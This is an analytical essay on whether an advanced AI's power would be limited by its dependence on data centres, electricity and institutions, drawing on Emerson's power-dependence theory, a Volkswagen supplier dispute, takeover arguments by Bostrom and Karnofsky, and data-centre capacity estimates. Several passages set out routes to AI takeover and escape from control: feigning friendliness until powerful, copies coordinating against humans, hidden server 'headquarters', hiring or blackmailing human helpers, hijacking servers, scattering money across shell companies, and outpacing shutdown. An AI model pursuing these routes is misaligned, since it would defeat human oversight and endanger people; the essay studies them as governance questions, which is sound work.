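# Would an advanced AI's power be limited by the places and institutions it depends on?

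## The claim, and when needing something limits power

An advanced AI system is a computer program, so it needs computers to run. The largest systems need many thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them, a steady supply of electricity, network links to the outside world, and people who repair things, pay bills and sign contracts. Others control most of this, not the AI. Writers on AI safety and AI governance disagree about whether this dependence would limit an AI's power. Some think it would limit even a very capable AI, because whoever controls those things could withhold them. Others answer that a capable enough system could find substitutes, win over the people who control its supplies, or become so useful that nobody would dare to switch it off.

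Suppose one company owns the most capable model in the world and runs it in four data centres (buildings full of computers, with their power and cooling), all in one country. A regional utility sells the electricity, and a foreign firm made the chips. A few hundred technicians can enter the buildings, and a single government can send inspectors or soldiers to all four sites. Now suppose the model starts to pursue aims its owners never gave it, or three executives start using it to take over the government. The claim is that the utility, the technicians and the government could together stop the model or the executives.

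Training is the long, expensive computation that produces a model. Serving means running the finished model, and takes far less hardware. Training produces a file of numbers called the weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the parameters that let a model turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run many copies of the model at once, so "the AI" in the example is many identical programs spread over four buildings. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights). Hosting sites can later take the file down, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already stored, and theft of the weights would have much the same effect as publishing them.

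Many models also work as agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses that word for an AI that, with little or no human oversight, makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or giving work to other agents. A model that only answers questions can do little about its electricity supply except through the people who read its answers, but an agent with access to a bank account could sign up with a second supplier.

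### Three versions of the claim, two kinds of actor

People who say that dependence would limit an AI can mean different things, and evidence for one version of the claim is often weak evidence for another.

One version of the claim is about physical location. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains that energy, carbon and water set hard limits on where AI can run. A project may meet every legal requirement and still be infeasible because the region cannot power or cool it. The paper covers which countries can host AI, however, not how anyone could restrain an AI. Large computing sites do need unusual locations, but controlling those locations is not enough to control the AI if a copy of its weights can run at a smaller site.

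Another version of the claim is that an AI's power would be limited by its reliance on human organisations and networks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes infrastructure as a "gatekeeping layer" that determines who can build AI and on what terms they can deploy it, and AI depends on inputs ranging from semiconductors and rare minerals to data labour, spread over many jurisdictions. This version would still hold if an AI moved to another building, because it would need a landlord, a power grid and a bank there too. It would fail if machines could do the work instead, or if people would do it for the AI regardless of what their employers or governments want.

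In the version of the claim about distributed institutions, courts, states, firms and the press can limit a central power because each has its own authority, even if nobody withholds a supply. A central power with all the electricity it can use may still face a court that rules against it and a rival state with its own army. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, give a reason to doubt that past experience carries over to AI. Physical plants, specialised staff and regulatory chokepoints slowed the spread of nuclear energy, heavy industry and pharmaceuticals, whereas organisations can copy and use an improvement in AI at little extra cost. Shu and Wei propose denying an AI control over irreversible decisions, critical resources and the expansion of its own capacity. They derive a theorem that human institutions stay in charge under those restrictions. However, the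 theorem assumes that the restrictions always hold, and the paper also describes how pressure for efficiency weakens those restrictions.

A centralised AI actor is an AI system, or many copies of one, pursuing a single set of aims, which may be its own or those of a small group that commands it. Writing on loss of control is usually about an AI acting for itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most authors treat loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain the AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which the AI works against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or fear falling behind competitors. An AI serving a small group is a different problem,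 because harmful use can begin with a system that works exactly as intended, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out.

An AI acting for itself depends on different people and institutions than a small group using an AI does. The AI has no legal standing, so every lease and account must be in someone else's name, and it also depends on the company that owns it. A small group may own the data centres outright, employ good lawyers and even command the police, but its members can be arrested and can fall out with each other. Cutting the power to the same four buildings would mean a company acting against its own software if the AI is acting for itself, and a state acting against a company, or one part of a state against another, if a group is using it.

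### Emerson's theory of power and dependence

Needing something doesn't always make an actor weak. Everyone needs electricity, but hardly anyone takes orders from the electricity company. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson gave a general account of when need does create weakness, for both people and groups. He argued that power is a property of a relation, and objected to the habit of treating it as something a person simply has. On his view, calling someone powerful is meaningless unless we also say over whom.

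He built the theory from two definitions. The dependence of B on A rises with how much B has invested in goals that A can help or hinder, and falls with how easily B can reach those goals without A, counting what the alternatives would cost. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome. His central premise joins the two:

A's power over B = B's dependence on A

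Emerson specified only whether each variable raises or lowers dependence, and left the exact formula to experiment. He defined "goal" broadly enough to include rewards nobody consciously seeks, which makes it easier to extend his account to AI, though he did not do so himself. For an AI, "how much B wants it" can mean how far its aims require the thing.

The same equation also holds with A and B exchanged. Let A be the utility and B the AI actor. The AI actor needs electricity from the utility, which needs money from the AI actor, its largest customer. Emerson held that these two dependences do not cancel out. He called the difference between them the power advantage and their average the cohesion of the relation. Suppose, on an invented scale of ten, that the AI actor's dependence on the utility is 9 and the utility's dependence on the AI actor is 8. The utility has an advantage of 1, in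 a relation with a cohesion of 8.5. With dependences of 2 and 1, the advantage is the same, but either party could leave much more easily. Later research on firms treated these two quantities separately. Gulati and Sytch (2007) summarise work by Casciaro and Piskorski, who argued that high joint dependence makes it easier for the weaker firm to absorb its stronger partner through a merger. If this also applies to utilities and AI actors, an AI actor might end up buying a utility that relies on it for most of its income.

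Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable because they encourage the stronger party to use its advantage. The weaker party may respond by changing its values until complying hurts less. Emerson called this cost reduction, and it leaves the inequality unchanged. Or the weaker party may change how much one party depends on the other, and under his definitions there are exactly four ways to do that. In the examples that follow, A is the stronger party, such as a company that rents out computers, and B is an AI actor that runs on them.

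1. B comes to need less of what A controls. Emerson's example is a child who loses interest in playing with a domineering friend. An AI actor could run a smaller model, or drop the plans that require a giant data centre.
2. B finds other sources. Home builders who all depend on one loan agent are ready customers for a new one. An AI actor could rent computers from several companies at once.
3. A comes to want more of what B controls. Groups do this when they give status to a member they are afraid of losing, since prestige costs the giver little. An AI actor could do the rental company's accounts and scheduling so well that its managers would hate to go back.
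4. A loses its alternatives to B. This is the logic of a trade union: an employer who could replace any one worker cannot replace all of them together. Copies of one model are close to a ready-made union. If the rental company's contractor and its backup contractor both use the same model, dismissing one of them changes very little.

The scheme also applies when people depend on an AI. A government that has come to depend on one is the weaker party, but it too can reduce its dependence by keeping trained staff in reserve or paying for a rival system.

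Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied Emerson's ideas to firms in 1978, under the name of resource dependence theory. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, judged the theory well confirmed. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, are more guarded. The early studies of mergers and shared directors used averages for whole industries, which may be a poor guide to what any single firm does. All of this evidence also concerns people and organisations, none of which could copy itself. The theory is useful for sorting the questions about AI, but it does not predict the answers.

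Pfeffer and Salancik added two points that matter for machines. A resource can be a tiny share of an organisation's costs and still be critical, if the organisation stops without it. The supplier's power also depends on how much discretion it has. Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* gives the example of electricity, which every organisation needs but the electric company cannot simply refuse to sell.

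### Four conditions

Power in Emerson's sense is only potential, so a dependence limits an AI actor only if somebody can use it soon enough to matter. That suggests a test with four conditions. This report's list combines definitions from Emerson and the resource dependence school with practical points about timing and cost.

1. Someone else controls the thing.
2. The actor cannot replace it in time.
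3. The controller notices the problem and decides to act in time.
4. The controller can bear the cost of withholding the thing.

To limit an AI's power, those who control what it needs must have both the legal right and the practical ability to withhold it. A utility with a statutory duty to supply may need a government order before it can disconnect anyone, and a company that owns a building has less control over it than ownership suggests if the AI runs the locks.

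Copies also count as replacements. If someone shuts down a data centre running an AI but the same weights are running in another, the AI has replaced what it lost.

Nienhüser points out that even between human organisations, those who make demands often cannot judge whether the other side has met them, and that a dependent organisation can create the illusion of compliance or suppress information. Chin and colleagues use engineering terms to argue that staying in control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which breaks if any stage fails. Intervening at the wrong moment also counts as a failure.

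How much a controller loses by withholding something depends on how much it needs the actor, which is the dependence in Emerson's second equation. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation can keep both the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system and yet find it very hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative. They write that a simple shutdown assumes people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. These assumptions are close to the conditions above.

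"In time" can be made a little more exact. Let *s* be how long the actor can run on what it has stored, *r* how long it needs to arrange a replacement, and *d* the head start it gets before the controller notices and decides to act. Withholding hurts the actor only if *r* is greater than *s* + *d*. An actor that needs 180 days to arrange another source of power, has fuel for two days and gets a head start of 90 days will be without power for 88 days. If its head start is 200 days, the cut has no effect. The controller must also be able to hold out for longer than *s*, or it will give in before the actor runs short.

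A particular dependence limits the actor only if all four conditions hold. But an actor with many dependences is limited if even one of them meets all four, so an AI that no longer needed the utility might still stop for lack of spare parts. To escape every limit, the AI has to make at least one condition fail for each dependence. This supports the case for a ceiling on its power, but less than the number of dependences suggests, because the conditions overlap and one failure can remove several limits at once. The same few officials may have to notice the problem whichever supply they mean to cut, and the same public would suffer from the cut. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about safeguards in general, which may look separate and still fail together because they rely on the same institutions or sources of information.

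### A carmaker and its supplier

A dispute in the German car industry shows how the conditions apply between firms. In June 2016 Volkswagen cancelled a €500 million contract with Car Trim, a maker of seat covers in the Prevent Group. Smith (2016), in *VW's Battle With Contractors Gets Unusually Messy*, reports that when Volkswagen refused Prevent's request for compensation, Car Trim and a sister company that cast gearbox parts stopped delivering in August. Within days Volkswagen had halted or partly halted work at six of its biggest plants, affecting 28,000 workers.

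Here Volkswagen is the dependent actor and Prevent the controller. Prevent had the parts, but its control over them was less secure than it looked, because a court had ordered it to resume deliveries and Volkswagen had applied to seize the stock with the help of bailiffs. Volkswagen could not replace the parts within a week. Prevent did not need to detect anything, since it had known of its grievance since June. Its weak point was the cost of withholding the parts. Close to 70 percent of the Prevent group's orders came from Volkswagen's home base, according to a Bild newspaper report cited in DW's *The strange tale of Volkswagen and its Bosnian supplier* (2018), and one industry expert warned during the stoppage that Prevent might be committing "hara kiri".

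Volkswagen paid after six days. Prevent had asked for about €58 million and reportedly got €13 million (Rauwald 2016, *VW said to pay nearly $15 million compensation to supplier*). Depending on Prevent therefore limited the world's largest carmaker, which had to pay for a decision it had meant to impose without compensation, though it paid less than a quarter of the demand.

Within a week of the settlement, Volkswagen's chief executive said the company was reviewing its procurement strategy to avoid a repeat (Fortune, 2016). This was Emerson's second operation, finding other sources, and Volkswagen had the patience and money to carry it out. In March 2018, with other suppliers under contract, Volkswagen dropped three Prevent companies without notice, according to Prevent's statement in Castings SA's *VW cancels contracts with Prevent Group after supply problems*. Prevent put the cost of replacing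 its deliveries at more than €100 million. Prevent was not a neutral judge, but if the figure is roughly right, Volkswagen was willing to spend several times the 2016 settlement to depend less on Prevent.

Prevent's hold on Volkswagen was strong in August 2016 and much weaker nineteen months later, although Volkswagen kept one contract with the group, for crankshafts and engine blocks from Neue Halberg-Guss, according to Castings SA. By stopping deliveries to bargain and then resuming them, Prevent had warned Volkswagen and given it time to reduce its dependence. A government that cut off an AI actor's electricity and restored it in return for promises would run the same risk, and the AI actor might need much less than nineteen months to reduce its own dependence. Cutting off the supply permanently removes that risk, but the controller then has to be able to manage without the AI permanently.

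## Whether intelligence gives power without institutions

An AI acting for itself would not start with Volkswagen's money or choice of suppliers. Some writers think a sufficiently intelligent system would soon acquire both, so it hardly matters who controls its supplies at first. Others think intelligence gives a system very little power unless people and organisations let it act.

### Two arguments that intelligence is enough

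The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument on this question in *Superintelligence* (2014). He identified six skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world, and called them cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists them as intelligence amplification (making itself more intelligent), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has the hacking superpower, for example, only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of civilisation combined.

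The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI could become so good at AI research that it does most of the work of improving itself.
2. It could use that skill to build whichever superpowers it still lacks.
3. With those superpowers, it could hide its aims and escape human control while it prepares.
4. It could turn the same skills into money, hardware, human helpers and weapons before anyone could stop it.

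Bostrom concludes that an advanced AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. In his scenario, the AI pretends to be friendly while it prepares. Once it acts openly, it may begin by killing the people who could oppose it.

Much of Bostrom's argument follows from how he defines a superpower. An AI that is better at strategy and hacking than everybody else put together would unsurprisingly win. It is harder to say whether a system could reach that level while other people still control its computers. Bostrom also thinks that human intelligence is already sufficient to take over much of the reachable universe, but only for a patient, internally united agent with no opponents. Nobody would be withholding anything from such an agent, so this claim has no bearing on whether an AI's power would be limited by the places and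 institutions it depends on.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered a version of this argument that assumes an AI can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Using the researcher Ajeya Cotra's computing estimates, Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

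His premises are different from Bostrom's:

1. Each copy could do whatever a skilled human can do remotely.
2. The copies could come to rival the human population in number and resources.
3. They could coordinate with each other against humans.
4. They could find somewhere to run where humans could not shut them down.

He concludes from these that AIs could defeat all of humanity without being any cleverer than people. He compares the copies to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would surely worry about them. But unlike people on another planet, who would have their own power stations, the copies would depend on ours.

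Karnofsky addresses this in his fourth premise. He grants that the threat of being unplugged would make things harder for the AIs, but sketches several ways round it. They might recruit people, by promises or threats, to rent servers and buy property in their own names. They might take over a company's servers and deceive the company into thinking the servers were doing useful work. If AIs already operated enough military drones, they might defend territory or strike a deal with a government. He calls the result an "AI headquarters", and thinks a fairly modest one could house a huge population of AIs. He describes this part as speculative, and it is hard to reconcile with his numbers. Running the several hundred million copies would take as much computing power as the original training did, which would be difficult to hide. A secret headquarters would have to begin with far fewer copies,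 unless each copy now needed much less computing power.

### Whether a cleverer system is a more powerful one

Bostrom supports his argument with human evolution. A comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave our species a spectacular gain in physical power, so a further increase in intelligence might do the same for a machine. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as a man does to a mouse. Davis asks whether the relation might be more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since an elephant has a vastly larger brain than a mouse but no control over mice.

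Davis was also unimpressed by speed. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do everything B can do, but it takes ten times as long.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, argues in its reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, that the time an AI could save is what makes it dangerous. Transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire, and a community of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than humans could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. The reply adds that someone who went back a thousand years with all of today's knowledge and technology could plausibly come to dominate the period.

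Speed helps less when the AI has to wait for something. Take again the AI actor that needs 180 days to arrange another source of power, and suppose that 30 of those days go on planning and 150 on permits, deliveries and electrical work. Thinking a million times faster cuts the 30 days to under three seconds and leaves the other 150 as they were. If *t* is the thinking time, *w* the waiting time and *k* the speed-up, the time needed for a replacement is

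*r* = *t*/*k* + *w*

which never falls below *w*. MIRI accepts a point of this kind. If a breakthrough needs a giant particle accelerator, building the accelerator may hold the AI up more than thinking does, and humans would then find the AI easier to monitor. Still, a fast thinker can spend its spare centuries looking for a plan with a smaller *w*, such as breaking into computers that already have power.

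MIRI's other answer to Davis is that a decisive advantage does not require omnipotence. Humans have one over chimpanzees, although human power has many limits. That seems right, but this comparison, like the one between elephants and mice, involves species that can live without each other, while an AI that runs on someone else's electricity depends on its supplier.

People also dispute what made humans powerful. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader observed that people 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but a tiny fraction of our power, and credited the difference to language, writing and accumulated technique. Another objected that Stone Age humans had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never managed. Both are probably right, in that intelligence brought an early advantage and most of the later gains came from what people had accumulated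 and organised together. A model acquires much of the stored knowledge because developers train it on so much human writing, but it does not acquire the factories and armies, which belong to other people.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point about individuals in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He argues that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Political leaders are powerful because they have the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire.

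Patel's example somewhat weakens Bostrom's case for a single brilliant system, but it may support Karnofsky's. If intelligence gives power mainly to groups, then a vast number of cooperating copies could gain power from it, and one of Patel's readers made a similar argument in reply. But Britain's inventors had a state, a navy and a legal system around them, and the copies would have to obtain the equivalent. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, in which case AI would gain power through an institution, the company.

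### What people allow a system to do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the terms in which Bostrom and Davis argued. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they dismiss intelligence as too ill-defined to compare across species. They say that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. This definition is broader than Emerson's, in which power is always over somebody. By Narayanan and Kapoor's measure, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with their remote ancestors, because they have far better tools, though much the same biology.

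Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to go on increasing indefinitely. They break the fear of losing control into two steps: more capability leads to more power, and more power leads to loss of control. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about stopping the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making sure that a very powerful AI would not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring that much power. Their methods come from ordinary engineering and include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and the security principle of "least privilege", under which a program gets access only to what its task requires.

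They think organisations already do much of this for their own reasons. A company will test a system on less important decisions long before letting it make consequential ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than trust it with anything important.

That deals well with a stupid or over-literal machine, but less well with the AI in Bostrom's third premise, which behaves itself until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect lies. Developers may be able to catch deception this way, but a trial period is good evidence about later behaviour only if the system cannot tell a trial from real use, or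 has no reason to act differently.

In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". They conclude that an AI could not remove these limits by improving its own design. For example, a model that rewrote its own code would still have no licence to practise medicine. But as the words in brackets suggest, and as they say openly, their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. A limit that people ought to maintain constrains an AI only while people maintain it.

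In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor kept to this position but made some large concessions. In May they published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which argues against trying to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands by controlling a single chokepoint. Governments could partly enforce limits on nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI, and think rival states can match the leading models within months. So they favour resilience, meaning defences spread across hospitals, power grids, suppliers of synthetic DNA and so on. Their view gives little support to the idea of limiting an AI by controlling a place, even though they are among the best-known critics of the superintelligence argument.

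They also admit that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires. The first admission matters for Narayanan's keynote two months later, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), which argued that the bottlenecks to superintelligence lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for example, needs clinical trials, often with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and more computation cannot remove that step. But trials take so long because people insist on knowing that a treatment is safe and works, so an AI that meant to harm people could skip them.

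Narayanan also discussed AI systems that own companies and hire and fire people. He called that future dystopian whether or not the AI's aims are good, and said that preventing it will take policy, politics and hard work. Karnofsky expects companies to give AIs a large role in their decisions because doing so will be profitable. Neither seems to doubt that an AI in charge of many companies would have real power. They disagree about whether people will put an AI in that position, which depends far more on people's choices than on the AI's intelligence.

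### Acting through other people and other people's machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think an AI could act in the physical world even if nobody put it in charge of anything. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's website, argues that an AI that can reach users or the internet could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask them for help, much as crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. It could do online whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. It might also take control of robots, or need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

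When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, large numbers of users demanded it back, though the model had made no effort to recruit them. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. After discussing several incidents with AI agents, including one that involved the model-sharing company Hugging Face, One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent can make a plan, adjust it when it hits problems, coordinate over time and involve real people without being asked to. The old objection that a program has no body is therefore weak. Sienicki and Sienicki agree, but more cautiously. They consider a robotic body one channel of influence among several, and they add that the evidence that language models can use software tools does not show that they could reliably run critical infrastructure.

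It is less clear how much people would do for an AI. Turning up for a parade takes an evening. GPT-4o's admirers could complain to OpenAI, but they could not restore the model themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticize existing persuasion tests because participants give up very little, at most a £20 bonus that goes to charity.

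If the prediction is right, an AI would probably struggle to persuade a guard to open a gate and go to jail for it. But the prediction does not cover payment. Someone who is paid well to rent a warehouse or receive a parcel is acting in their own interest, and need not know who the customer is. An AI with funds could therefore get a lot of help without unusual powers of persuasion, but it could not easily get help that continues after the money stops or the police arrive. The crime bosses are a useful comparison because they usually had an organisation before they went to prison, and running it did not get them out.

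People are also hard to predict. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to show that some abilities have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, which is why detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days. They think some human behaviour is probably unpredictable for the same reason, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. Readers replied that steering a system does not require forecasting it. A good pinball player, for example, keeps the ball within reach of the flippers without computing its whole path. Another reader added that this requires ongoing intervention, because a chaotic system drifts away once the controller loses contact with it. An AI that steered its human helpers through constant small corrections would therefore need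 to stay in contact with them.

Money has similar weaknesses, because an account balance is worth something only while banks and courts honour it. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* worried about an AI that traded shares well enough to gather trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would sooner shut the stock markets than tolerate such dominance by one actor, and would make traders turn up in person and sign on paper. However, that argument depends on everyone being able to see that there is one actor. If the AI held the same trillions through ten thousand companies, each with a human director, people might not think of closing the markets until it had spent much of the money.

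### Ability and access

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a useful way to sort these claims. They write a system's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for the authority others have delegated to the system, k for its coordination and coupling with other systems, and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. They do not specify the function F, and they do not claim that every factor has to be present. Only c is intelligence in the usual sense. A fairly limited system can have large effects if many organisations rely on it. They also distinguish what a system has permission to do from what it can actually do, since its technical access may be wider than its authorisation.

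Each of Bostrom's superpowers combines an ability with some kind of access:

| Superpower | What Bostrom's AI would use it for | What it needs besides ability |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving itself | Computers for experiments and training |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Information about opponents, and some means of carrying out the plan |
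| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support | A channel to people who have something it can use |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | A connection to the target |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Laboratories, materials and factories |
| Economic productivity | Earning money | Customers, and accounts in somebody's name |

Hacking and social manipulation matter most in this list because they produce access. An AI with these abilities could break into a bank without having an account there, or fool an administrator instead of needing the password. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's two steps harder to separate than they look, since withholding power from a system works less well as the system gets better at taking it. The AI still needs a first connection, however. Davis wanted to deny it the most dangerous ones by leaving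 power grids and nuclear weapons to conventional programs whose behaviour engineers understand well. He also wanted every robot to have an off switch that it could not reach, but conceded that a foolish or malicious person might build a system that controlled its own switch.

The premises of the two arguments divide in a similar way. Bostrom's first two and Karnofsky's first are mainly about ability. Both sides expect abilities to keep growing, so their main disagreement is about other premises. Karnofsky's third premise is about what the copies would want as well as what they could do. He thinks a balance of power among many AIs protects nobody if the AIs side with one another. Both conclusions depend on the remaining premises, which are about acquiring and keeping things that belong to other people.

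There is good evidence that an AI could start to act outside its computers, and intelligence would help it do so, but it is harder to judge whether the AI could keep the money, servers and helpers it acquired. A bank can freeze an account, a company can wipe a server that someone has broken into, and a hired helper can go to the police. Each of these responses requires a person who notices and is willing to act, and the AI would be working to prevent both. We can't predict the outcome from the AI's intelligence alone, because some resources are much easier to steal, hide or replace than others. An AI might keep a copy of itself running on rented servers for years without anyone noticing, and still be unable to replace a burnt-out electrical transformer without asking people who could refuse.

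## Where the hardware is and how many places could run the system

Only a small number of buildings in the world can train the most capable AI models, but thousands of places could probably run a trained model because that takes much less hardware. Location would limit an AI most if only a few buildings could run it. Governments could then watch those buildings, and an AI that lost access to one would have almost nowhere else to run.

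### The largest sites

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of 99 large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would compute as fast as the site. The table lists the five largest of these sites and, for comparison, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, with figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

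| Site | Owner | Power for computers (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

The computers at any of the three largest AI data centers could use more electricity than the city of San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Including cooling and other equipment, the 99 ranked sites have a total capacity of about 20 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 was still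 in second place in the ranking of 6 November 2026, with 946 megawatts.

Most of this hardware is in the United States. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the US had about three-quarters of the world's performance from clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and China had 15 percent. Counting by owner instead of location, Epoch AI separately estimated that Chinese companies had just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

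Outsiders can use overhead images to estimate a data center's capacity and look for signs that it is in use. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on Horinger's roofs and calculated how much heat they could remove. They excluded a whole zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. In one image, coloured "ghosts" around some fans indicated that the fans were turning and the buildings were therefore in use. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity at about 7 percent of Colossus 2's, which would fall to between 5 and 6 percent using the newer figure for Colossus 2.

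Cooling towers are easier to count than chips, though. Cottier and Bye had to infer the number of chips from Huawei's sales, and their 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000, but barely changed its estimate of the site's power (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). In *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, James (2026) relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt would give nearly half a million H100-equivalents, but Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found no site that large. Perhaps little of the Z.ai site is running yet, or perhaps a careful search of satellite images can miss a very large site.

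A government with spies and inspectors should be able to find large computing sites. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on their book's website, that states could find every site that matters as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. Each chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site that size needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Putting the computers inside a mountain would not hide the power supply. They roughly estimate that running 10,000 chips on diesel generators would take about one tank truck of fuel a day, and that 200,000 chips would take about 20 trucks a day.

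A lost training site would also take a long time to replace. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing to February 2025 and the first working cluster to October of that year, which is very fast. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation. So the waiting time *w* for a new training site is somewhere between eight months and two years.

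A government may know where a site is without controlling it. Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report* that a firm may have its headquarters in one country and its plant in another, and that neither connection by itself gives a government control. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use them too. The site is in Tennessee, and gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi help to power it. In the United Arab Emirates, the Emirati firm G42 owns a site intended for OpenAI. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the practical ability to observe a system and act on it). A government trying to stop an AI would need some of both.

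### How much hardware one copy needs

To run a model at a useful speed, an operator loads its weights into the memory of specialised chips called accelerators. The number of chips is easy to work out:

accelerators = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per accelerator

and the result has to be rounded up. A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights, and a byte is a unit of storage. Developers can store each parameter in two bytes, one byte or half a byte, usually losing a little accuracy as they go down.

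The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes eight H200s. One ordinary server holds eight, with 1,128 gigabytes in all. According to longform.social, this is the most powerful configuration that Chinese AI companies can use under export controls. The 128 gigabytes left over after loading the weights can hold temporary data for tasks in progress.

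Kimi K2.5, one of the leading open-weight models of early 2026, also has about a trillion parameters. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes most of them at half a byte each. At that size, the whole model would take up about 500 gigabytes and fit on four H200s. Moonshot stores some parts more precisely, so it would need five. The leading American developers do not publish the size of their best models. If one of those models has ten trillion parameters at one byte each, it would need 71 accelerators, which is only about one large rack of equipment.

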